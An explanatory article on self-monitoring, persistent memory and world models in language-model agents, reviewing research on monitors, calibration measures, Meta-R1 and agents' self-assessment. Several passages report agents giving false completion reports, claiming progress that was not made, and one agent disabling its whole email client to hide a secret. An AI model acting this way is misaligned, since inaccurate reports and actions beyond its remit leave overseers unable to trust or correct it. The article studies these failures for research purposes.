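# Self-monitoring, persistent memory and world models in language-model agents

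## Language-model agents and the three added components

A language-model agent is a large language model that a computer program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads some text, chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and receives the result as more text. Engineers call this program the *harness*. It builds the model's input, carries out the model's chosen actions, and usually sets limits on time and spending. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

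Developers often add further components to this arrangement. A *monitor* estimates how well the agent's work is going. A *persistent memory* keeps information after a session ends. A *world model* predicts what an action will do before the agent takes it. Some of these are already available in commercial products. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes two features offered to customers, memory and "outcomes", the second of which grades an agent's work against a written rubric. The writing tool Spiral uses both. It takes its editorial principles and the user's voice from memory, scores each draft against them, and returns only the drafts that pass.

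Whether these components improve an agent's performance is a separate question from whether they give it any representation of itself, though an answer to the first is easily mistaken for an answer to the second.

### One turn of the loop

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces how it handles a request to add a diagram to a project's README file. The harness first builds a list of items for the model to read: definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, a message with the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role that sets how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role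 marks the model's own earlier messages.

The model reads the list and produces text. It cannot open a file itself, so the text may be a request for a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the printed file to the list, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without a tool request, which ends the turn. A turn in Bolin's sense can contain hundreds of tool calls. A step is one model call and any tool call that follows it.

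Codex does not rely on the server to store the conversation, so the harness sends the whole list again at every step. If each step adds about *k* tokens (the pieces of words that models read), then *n* steps send a total of *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk*, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. OpenAI reduces the computation needed by reusing earlier results for the part of the list that has not changed. The list can also outgrow the context window, which is the most text, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the list with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far.

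A bare model forgets between sessions because its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same no matter how long the agent works. Whatever the agent learns during a session is kept only in the list, and each new session starts a new list. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Codex loads instruction files at the start of a session, but these contain only what somebody has already written in them.

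The basic loop also has no check on the work except the model that did it. The turn ends when the model writes its closing message, and the harness does not compare that message with the state of the files. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) gives an invented but familiar example in which a coding agent edits a file to fix a failing test, overwrites part of its own edit, bringing back the original mistake, and then reports the test fixed without rerunning it. A capable model will often rerun the test unprompted, but the loop does not require it.

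The bare loop also has no step for predicting what an action will do. Upreti and colleagues write an agent's run as a sequence (*o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the agent observes next. A world model here means one that predicts *o*ᵢ from a proposed action *a*ᵢ and everything before it. The bare loop simply executes *a*ᵢ and returns the real *o*ᵢ, after the command has already had its effect. The language model has surely learned something about what commands do, since its training text is full of commands and their output, and it may even write down a prediction before acting. But the loop neither requires a prediction nor compares it with the outcome. Upreti and colleagues describe the resulting knowledge as fragments scattered over prompts, weights, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect or correct.

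### A service that keeps failing

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair an order service that breaks down every night. On Monday the agent finds slow database queries in the logs, raises a time limit, runs the tests, which pass, and reports that the service is repaired. The service fails again that night. On Tuesday an engineer opens a new session, and the agent reads the same kind of logs and raises the same time limit. On Wednesday it finds the real cause, a missing index on the orders table, and writes a command to add one. On this database, that command blocks all new orders while it runs.

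On Monday, a monitor would run after the tests pass and before the report. It would estimate the chance that the repair holds, and that estimate should be low because the tests do not reproduce the load of a busy night. The agent could then run a test under heavier load, or tell the engineer that the repair was a guess.

The agent would write to memory at the end of Monday's session and read from it at the start of Tuesday's. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives the model a directory where it can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. If the agent had noted that it already raised the time limit, it would see on Tuesday that the task had failed anyway and would not raise the limit again.

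On Wednesday, the world model would run after the agent has written the command and before the harness executes it. Given the history and the command, the model would predict that new orders will stall. The agent could then look for a way to build the index without blocking writes to the table, or wait for a quiet hour.

Any of these components can also do harm. If the agent wrongly notes on Monday that raising the time limit fixed the problem, it starts Tuesday with a false belief that an agent without persistent memory would not have. A monitor that always reports high confidence adds computation and gives false reassurance, and an inaccurate world model of the database could lead the agent to run the command.

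The value of a component also depends on the model inside the harness. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as the end of its context window, so the engineer cleared the window and started a fresh agent with handoff notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short sprints, but kept a separate evaluator, which still helped on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone and was only overhead on easier ones. A component that helped a year ago may therefore be useless now. Researchers can test this with an *ablation*, in which they remove the component and measure the difference. If performance drops, the component itself may not be what helped, because an added component usually brings extra computation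 with it. A *capacity-matched control*, which is a comparison system of equal size without the component, guards against mistaking the effect of that computation for the effect of the component.

### Origins, and the difference between monitoring and control

These ideas are much older than language-model agents. In psychology, Flavell (1979) separated what people know about their own thinking from the experiences they have while thinking, such as the sense that they are not understanding a page. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, developed this work into a theory of two levels. World models have an even longer history. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, argued that thought is useful because it predicts, as when engineers design a safe bridge instead of "building them haphazard and waiting to see whether they collapse". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical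 Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea from Craik to Sutton's Dyna (1990), a learning system that combined real experience with planning in a learned model, and on to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained neural networks to compress what a game-playing agent saw and predict what would come next. In 2023, three designs for language-model agents appeared that later developers copied widely. *Generative Agents* gave simulated townspeople a running log of their experiences and had them write reflections on it. *MemGPT* moved text in and out of the context window much as an operating system moves data between fast and slow storage. *Reflexion* had an agent write a note on why an attempt failed and read it before trying again.

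Nelson and Narens divide a thinking system into an *object level*, which does the work, and a *meta level*, which contains a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. In *monitoring*, information from the object level updates the meta level's model. In *control*, information from the meta level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. They compare this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. In an agent, the object level is the ordinary loop of model calls and tool calls. The meta level is whatever reads the record of that loop and can intervene in it, which could be a second model, ordinary code, or the same model under a different prompt.

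Either of the two relations can exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and the reverse, a mechanism that acts without any feedback. Agents show something close to the first. The Anthropic engineer watched early versions of the evaluator identify real faults in an application, then call them minor and approve the work. The example fits only partly, because the evaluator's final verdict was itself wrong, but the correct observation in its text did not affect the decision.

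An outcome alone does not show whether the estimate was wrong or the action failed to follow from it. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test. The participants recalled 49 per cent. They may have misjudged how well they knew the items, or they may have had doubts and stopped anyway. Monday's false report of a repaired service has the same two possible explanations. If the agent put the chance of success at 95 per cent, it needs better estimates. If it put the chance at 40 per cent and still reported success, better estimates would not help, and the harness needs a rule that connects the estimate to an action.

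### Four senses of self-representation

A monitor's estimate is about the agent, and so is much of what the agent's memory holds. An agent with these parts therefore has a model of itself in a broad sense, since *self-representation* can cover any information in a system that is about that system and affects what it does or says. But this broad sense includes at least four different things, and evidence for one is often cited as evidence for another.

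A *stored self-description* is text in a prompt or memory that describes who the agent is, what it values or what it has done. The coding agent's memory file might contain the line "I run the full test suite before I report a repair". This line may be false, and an engineer can read, change or delete it.

*Self-modelling* means answering questions about one's own behaviour correctly, whether or not this involves looking inward. Suppose the engineer asks on Thursday whether the agent would skip a test suite that takes an hour to run. The agent says it would, and when the occasion comes, it does. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a taxonomy of mental abilities from Google DeepMind, remark that a system's knowledge of its own abilities and tendencies could count as a special case of its knowledge of the world.

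A *self-index* is a difference in a model's internal representations that marks a message as belonging to its own role. On Tuesday the sentence "the time limit is too low" might appear twice in the agent's context, once from the engineer and once from the agent. The model has a self-index if the numbers that it computes while reading the two copies differ in a consistent way that tracks whose message it is. This difference may reflect only the role label that the harness attaches to every message. Burnell and colleagues list a related ability, judging where a piece of information came from. That ability concerns what a system does, and a model could conceivably have a self-index but never use it to make such judgments.

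*Privileged access* is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. An agent would have it if, for example, it correctly reported that it nearly chose a different repair on Wednesday and nobody could have worked that out from the transcript. The condition that the observer has the same evidence matters because Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it in encrypted form, alongside a short summary that people can read. An engineer with only the summary has seen less than the model has, so if the agent explains its choice better than the engineer can, it may just have read more text.

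None of the four guarantees another. The agent may have the line about the full test suite in its memory and still skip the suite whenever the tests are slow. If it repeats the line when asked, its self-description is wrong. It could instead read the logs of its last forty sessions and correctly predict that it will skip the suite. This is self-modelling without privileged access, because a colleague with the same logs would make the same prediction. A self-index could mark all the agent's messages as its own without carrying any information about what the agent will do next. A model with an empty memory might accurately report one narrow internal fact, such as a near tie between two repairs, but be very poor at predicting its behaviour a day later.

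They can still influence each other, which is partly why people confuse them. An agent that reads "I run the full test suite" in a file at the start of each session may well start running it. If asked about its habits, the agent then answers correctly, but the file produced both the habit and the answer. To test whether the model knew anything about itself beyond what was in the file, an experimenter has to edit or remove the file and ask again.

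Whether such a system has subjective experience, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be one, is a further question. Upreti and colleagues state that they make no claims about consciousness in their criteria for agents, which include self-monitoring. Nelson and Narens treated even people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, and compared introspection to a telescope that someone studies to learn what it distorts. Researchers can treat an agent's statement that it feels unsure about a repair the same way. They may well find that repairs accompanied by such statements fail more often, but this would not show whether the agent feels anything.

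## How a self-monitor reads and steers an agent

The monitor that the coding agent lacked on Monday would have had three parts. The *signal* is the evidence about the work, the *evaluation* turns that evidence into an estimate, and the *intervention* is whatever the harness or the agent then does about it. A monitor can fail at any of them. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, write a similar chain as *u* → *z* → *a* → *h*ₜ₊₁. Here *u* is a by-product of the agent's work (such as a set of sampled answers), *z* is an assessment based on it, *a* is the action that a control rule picks in response, and *h*ₜ₊₁ is the state of the system afterwards. On their definition, a confidence score that is logged but affects nothing is not metacognition. They use "self" in a purely functional sense, without implying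 conscious introspection.

### Signals, their costs and their blind spots

The easiest way to get a signal is for the harness to ask the model for the chance that its last step was right, for example "85%". This takes a few extra tokens and no access to the model's internals. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks. Models favour high, round numbers, and training on human preferences can make this worse. The reports can also shift towards what the other person in the conversation seems to want. Because the number is itself output text, it may be accurate on average and still have little to do with what happened inside the model on a particular answer.

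As a model generates an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the provider exposes these probabilities, the harness can average those of the chosen tokens without another model call. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". The answer's token probabilities can understate the model's confidence in a fact because they are split among different phrasings, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Longer outputs also accumulate more uncertainty, whether or not they are wrong.

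Checking agreement among repeated samples deals with the wording problem. The harness runs the model *k* times, groups the answers by meaning, and counts how many fall in the largest group. This needs only text, but it takes *k* times as many model runs and misses any mistake that the model makes every time. It is also harder to apply to actions than to answers, because two different database queries may return the same rows, and the same call to an outside service can return different results an hour later.

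A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Once trained, it takes little enough compute to run at every step, but it requires access to those activations, which users of most commercial models do not have. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions still works for judging actions in a long run with tools.

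All of these signals come from the model, and nothing inside the model can reveal that a search engine has just returned an outdated page. To catch such errors, the harness has to check the world outside the model by running the tests, rereading the file or querying the database. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that reported tasks as completed while the state of the system showed otherwise. Rereading that state before the report would have exposed the mismatch. Checking a file can take milliseconds, while a slow test suite can take perhaps an hour. A check also covers only what it exercises, so passing tests, like Monday's, don't rule out other errors.

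### Calibration and discrimination

A numerical signal can be good in two ways. It is *calibrated* if the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks where the number is 0.8, and likewise for every other value. It *discriminates* if successes get higher numbers than failures, a property psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe a refinement called the M-ratio, which divides a measure of this sensitivity by a measure of task performance, so that a subject does not look self-aware just because it does the task well.

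Suppose the coding agent attempts ten repairs, and four hold while six fail. It reports 0.9 for each repair that holds and 0.8 for each that fails.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Here the success has the higher number in all 24 pairs of a success and a failure, so AUROC is 1.0, the maximum.

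*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the reports into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bins, weighted by bin size. With one bin for 0.9 and one for 0.8, the ECE is 0.4 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.6 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.52, which is very poor. A single wide bin would give |0.4 − 0.84| = 0.44 for the same reports, so an ECE means little unless the reader knows the bins.

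The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each report *c*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The ten repairs score (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.64)/10 = 0.388. An agent that reported 0.4 for every repair would do better on both measures, with a score of 0.24 and an ECE of zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so its reports would not help in deciding which repair to doubt.

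The agent with the perfect ranking is better because an engineer can correct its numbers. With enough past repairs, the engineer could learn that repairs rated 0.9 succeed and those rated 0.8 fail, and have the harness convert the numbers accordingly. This works only if new cases resemble the old ones, and the fortieth step of a run may look very different from the first.

Small risks of failure at each step also add up over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a run of 100 steps about 37 per cent. But steps are rarely independent, so a monitor that multiplies well-calibrated step scores can overestimate or underestimate the run's chance of success. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps whose success depends on the same fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so an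 agent that reports 0.5 at each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the reports gives 0.25 for the whole run. The true probability is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

### From an estimate to an action

Suppose a successful repair is worth 1 point, a failed one −4, and asking the engineer for help −0.5. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, attempting the repair is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 points on average. This is better than asking when 5*p* − 4 > −0.5, or *p* > 0.7.

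An agent that reports 0.8 acts, because 0.8 is above the threshold. If it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, its expected result is 5 × 0.4 − 4 = −2.0, four times the loss from asking. The agent with the ten repairs makes this mistake. Both its numbers exceed 0.7, so it attempts every repair and scores −20. Asking every time would have scored −5. With the corrected numbers, it would attempt the four good repairs and ask about the other six, for a total of 4 − 3 = +1.

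The threshold also depends on the stakes. If failure carries a penalty *L* and asking carries a penalty *k*, the agent should act when *p* > (*L* − *k*)/(1 + *L*). Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person, which is not. If the penalty for the wrong file is 0.5, the threshold is zero and the agent should never ask. If the penalty for the wrong email is 50, the agent needs to be about 97 per cent sure. Because no fixed cut-off on risk suits both cases, Lin and colleagues favour the *intervention advantage*, which is the expected value of stepping in at this point of the run minus the expected value of carrying on.

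Many monitors make the model try again instead of asking anyone, and a retry can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) works out when a retry is worthwhile. Let *e* be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *r* the chance that a retry fixes a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. Each retry then changes expected accuracy by *er* − (1 − *e*)*h*, and is worthwhile only if this gain outweighs the resources it uses. A monitor's AUROC is not enough to calculate the gain, because it does not determine *r* or *h*. If 60 per cent of flagged answers are wrong, and retries fix 30 per cent of those and spoil 20 per cent of the rest, the gain is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 per retry.

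Sethi also found a case where monitoring brought no gain. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, played a text game set in a house. Before each move, the monitor prompted the model with the same question in three other wordings and replaced the move if fewer than half of the replies matched. Over 30 tasks, the monitor's agreement score separated successful games from failed ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.990), yet the agent won the same 11 games as it did without the monitor. In a repeat with 90 games, the agent won the same 33 games with or without the monitor, but monitoring took 4.32 times as many model calls. The 90 games covered only 26 distinct set-ups, so the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 11 percentage points.

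In a later trial with a stronger model, the monitor replaced none of the answers to 60 arithmetic problems, so the trial provides no evidence on whether replacement works. Sethi recommends that researchers always publish how often the monitor intervened.

### Meta-R1: a small model watches a large one

Monitoring can also begin before the agent starts a task. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, object that most reasoning systems generate an answer first and check it afterwards. They cite a finding that models which start with a poor line of reasoning seldom recover, and lose nearly 20 per cent in accuracy. Their alternative, which they present without experiments, builds on the work of Flavell and of Nelson and Narens. The system first estimates how hard the task is and retrieves strategies that suit it. It then chooses a strategy, carries it out, evaluates the result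 and updates what it knows for the next round.

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar order and includes experiments, though on mathematics problems without tools. Its object level is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, and its meta level is a second model with only 1.5 or 3 billion.

The small model first restates the problem as a list of knowns, goals and constraints, and rates it easy, medium or difficult. The rating determines the large model's reasoning style and how long it may reason. As the large model reasons, the harness counts keywords in each chunk of its text. Terms such as "therefore", "theorem" and the equals sign count as factual tokens, while words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" count as thinking tokens. If factual tokens exceed 0.6 per cent of the chunk, the small model checks for factual errors, such as slips in arithmetic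 or misused theorems. If thinking tokens exceed 0.3 per cent, it checks for errors of method, such as repeating itself or switching strategy too often. When more than five chunks pass without a check, it checks for both kinds of error.

These thresholds are low. Four equals signs in a 500-token chunk trigger a factual check, so almost any stretch of algebra would do it. The keyword count is hardly any use for telling correct algebra from incorrect, so finding errors must depend mostly on the small model.

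If the small model confirms an error, it writes a short piece of advice. The harness inserts this into the large model's reasoning by setting the probability of each word of the advice to 1, so the large model generates the advice within its own text and continues from there. Once the budget runs out, the harness uses the same method to insert a statement that the thinking is finished, and the large model has to answer.

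With the 3-billion-parameter monitor, average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 84.0 to 87.0 per cent for the smaller reasoning model and from 87.4 to 89.5 per cent for the larger one. Token use fell by 31 and 24 per cent respectively. Dong and colleagues' headline gain of "up to 27.3%" is a relative improvement over one weak baseline on one benchmark, from 55.0 to 70.0 per cent. Soft Thinking, a rival method that needs no monitor, nearly matched the monitor's accuracy on the larger model, at 89.2 per cent.

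The ablations used the 14-billion-parameter model with the smallest monitor. Removing the checks during reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 0.7 points on MATH500, which is three or four problems out of 500. It also reduced token use slightly. Removing the planning stage raised average token use on GSM8K from 691 to 983, and removing the forced stop raised it to 971, but accuracy barely changed in either case. The checks therefore improved accuracy a little, while planning and the forced stop reduced token use. Dong and colleagues did not test advice inserted at random moments, so some of the accuracy gain may come from any interruption that makes the model recheck its work.

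### Monitors for deep search

Deep-search agents answer hard questions by alternating between reasoning and web searches. Their uncertainty alone is a poor sign that something is wrong, because an agent that has found conflicting sources ought to be unsure. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's uncertainty with the uncertainty in its evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues cite this design as an example of monitoring built into an agent.

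A fast monitor runs at every step. It groups the top five search results by similarity of meaning and computes the *searching entropy*, SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the weight of group *i*. SE is zero if all five documents fall into one group, and about 0.67 if they split three to two and are weighted equally. The monitor also computes the *reasoning entropy*, RE, which is the average spread of the model's token probabilities while it reasons. Sun and colleagues fit a straight line to past successful runs to predict RE from SE. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual RE is more than two standard deviations above or below the line. An RE that is too high means the agent is uncertain although the evidence is clear, and one that is too low means it is confident although its sources diverge.

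The grouping is a weak point. Two web pages about a painter that differ only in the town of birth could easily end up in the same group because their texts are so similar, and the monitor would then treat a contradiction as agreement.

An alarm triggers a slow monitor, a language model that acts as a critic. It receives the suspicious step and notes on the most similar past steps, two from successes and two from failures. If it finds an error, it adds a suggestion to the agent's context. The table compares this method with an ordinary critic that reviews every step without notes, giving average accuracy in per cent over four benchmarks.

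| Agent | Alone | With a critic at every step | With the fast and slow monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| MiroThinker | 44.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2 | 34.8 | 41.1 |

Sun and colleagues timed two agents and found that the ordinary critic lengthened runs by 12 to 22 per cent. The paired monitors lengthened them by only 3 to 7 per cent, because the slow monitor runs only after an alarm.

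Much of the benefit seems to come from the notes. On 100 questions from one benchmark, Tongyi-DeepResearch got 51 right alone and 62 with the full design. Removing searching entropy lowered the score to 57, and removing the notes lowered it to 53, below the 55 the agent got with the ordinary critic. GPT-5.2 wrote the notes from 500 earlier runs, so the monitored agents had help from a strong outside model that the unmonitored agents lacked. The ablations do not include an agent that reads the notes itself without a monitor, which might do nearly as well.

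The notes do help critics find mistakes. In a separate test, GPT-5 had to pick out the exact faulty step in logs of failed runs by teams of agents. With the notes, its success rate rose from 14 to 51 per cent on one set of logs and from 19 to 29 per cent on another.

### Who is the "self" in self-monitoring?

In the deep-search runs, the critic behind the slow monitor was always Qwen3-30B with the same instructions. This was self-monitoring in the everyday sense only when the agent was also Qwen3-30B, because a fresh copy of the model was then judging the model's own work. When the agent was MiroThinker, the critic was judging another model's work.

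A model can also judge its own work within the conversation that produced it. It then has access to its full reasoning, and could in principle use internal computation that never became text. But it also tends to stick to its earlier claims. Lin and colleagues cite work in which models defended an early false claim in later sentences, even though they could recognise it as false when shown it alone.

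A fresh copy of the model is a good choice of monitor because it has made no earlier claims that could bias its judgment. But it has the same weights, so it will probably also accept anything false that the model learned in training. A different model or plain code is less likely to share such errors, but it may be worse at the task. Meta-R1's monitor had at most about a fifth as many parameters as the model it corrected.

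Liu and colleagues note that researchers apply "metacognition" to many things, including simply reflecting on an answer and then revising it. For agents with a separate monitor, van Duijn and colleagues suggest that metacognition may belong to the system as a whole. On that reading, an agent monitors itself when one part of it inspects another. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't tell us what the language model knows about itself. A fresh copy of the model or a separate critic works from a transcript that any outsider could read, so its success is not evidence that the model has privileged access to its own internal states. Probes and entropy measures do use internal quantities, but outside code computes the results, and the model receives them only if the harness puts them into its context. Only a judgement made in the same context could show privileged access, and an experimenter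 would still have to rule out that the model had merely reread its own words.

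## How well agents judge their own work, and whether they act on it

Almost every agent judges its own work at least once, in the closing message that reports the job as done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe several false reports of this kind. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and free use of a command line, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client to try to protect a secret, and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

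Looking for the data again would have exposed the false reports however sure the agents were, so they did not need better confidence estimates. The study shows that false completion reports happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures. To measure how far an agent's judgement can be trusted in general, an experimenter has to collect many judgements and compare each with the outcome.

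### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well a model could predict its own success on 100 software repairs drawn at random from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of the model attempted each repair, and another copy estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. The estimating copy could read files but not run code. In one version it saw only the task and the untouched repository. In another it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. In a third it also saw the patch, but was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

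The table gives the mean estimate in each version, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Estimate before the work | Estimate after, ordinary review | Estimate after, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

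Every mean estimate is far above the true success rate. The estimates are also less accurate than if each model had given its overall success rate *p* every time. That would produce a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores across the table's three versions were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

The estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those from the ordinary review, although the reviewer had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case the repair needed the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser engine. Before the work, the model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success and named this as the biggest risk. The reviewer saw tidy code with a name filled in and estimated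 82 per cent, but the patch failed. The explanation is believable, but the effect may not be real. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after), and although all three models lean the same way, that would happen by chance one time in four.

The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, and for Claude the mean dropped from 58 to 37 to 17 per cent. Confidence fell about as much in the runs that succeeded, so the drop is little evidence that the model had noticed it was in trouble. Claude's calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 over the run, but only because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have ended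 successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

The bug hunt lowered all three models' estimates. In one case, a patch added a missing field to a list of things to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of working. The bug hunter followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the field, and gave it 25 per cent. The patch failed. Across all the models, ordinary reviewers rated 72 per cent of the failed patches at 70 per cent or higher, compared with 45 per cent for bug hunters. A harness that used the bug hunters' estimates and accepted every patch at or above that threshold would still let through almost half of the bad ones.

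The bug hunt lowered GPT's estimates without making GPT better at telling working patches from broken ones. The estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on broken ones, so an engineer could get the same benefit by rescaling the ordinary estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Those two models may have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much as the ordinary estimates, at $0.52 per patch against $0.23.

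Kaddour and colleagues examined whether models simply favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches at 74 per cent on average and Gemini's at 51. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91 per cent against 72 for its own, and both models were overconfident about their own patches and each other's.

### Losing track of progress

In those experiments, a fresh copy of the model judged the work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and had the working agent judge itself at every step. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each attempted 100 tasks in a simulated home, from waving a hand to finding a mop and cleaning up a stain. At each step, the agent received a picture of what was in front of it and a written list of visible objects. Before choosing its next action, it reported which requirements of the task it had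 met so far, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It also forecast the outcome before starting and reviewed the run afterwards, and it gave a confidence rating with every report.

The simulator sometimes made the agent drop an object or stop short of its destination. It gave no error message, so the agent could find out only by looking. About half of the runs had at least one such disturbance.

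At first, the models predicted almost complete success, but their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the run went on. Their judgements of current progress became less accurate, and late in the run they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues think this is because forecasting gets easier as less of the future is left to predict, while judging progress gets harder. Early on, the right answer about progress is usually that nothing has been completed yet. Later, the agent has to check which of several actions worked and whether earlier results still hold.

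The models were good at noticing real progress but often reported progress when nothing had changed. One agent that had to eat some bread ate an aubergine instead and reported with 96 per cent confidence that it had made progress. Confusion over the object accounted for 71 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports. The models also missed setbacks. When the simulator made one agent drop its bread, the agent took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating. As with the undeleted secrets, it didn't use the available evidence, even though the bread was in plain view on the floor and the agent's hunger reading had not changed.

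Such mistakes also affected the forecasts. When an agent falsely claimed progress and changed its forecast in the same report, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 points on average, and the accuracy of the forecast fell by 27.3 points.

Even so, the stated confidence carried some information. For judgements of current progress, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.93 for Terra. For forecasts made before the start, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, well above anything in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Better models may be part of the reason. The mix of tasks probably matters too, because it takes little insight to be surer of waving a hand than of completing a chore with several stages, whereas 100 hard repairs to large programs may look much alike. Yang and colleagues also fitted a simple correction that stretches or shifts each model's confidence without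 changing which reports it doubts most. This reduced the calibration error for every model and every type of report. For DeepSeek's forecasts before the start, the error fell from 55 to 13 per cent.

### Keeping an answer or withdrawing it

Confidence that ranks judgements correctly is useful only if it guides action. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) looked for a link between confidence and action in 20 models, using single questions instead of agent tasks. The battery has 524 items in six sets. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the *withdraw delta*, the percentage of wrong answers that the model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers that it withdraws. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points, while a model that keeps every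 answer scores zero.

Cacioli sorts the models using Nelson and Narens's scheme, in which monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Eight models had deltas of at least 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4, and Cacioli classes their monitoring and control as coupled. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95 per cent of their answers whether right or wrong. Cacioli calls this pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones might also keep them all, and the test does not separately measure whether a model can distinguish them.

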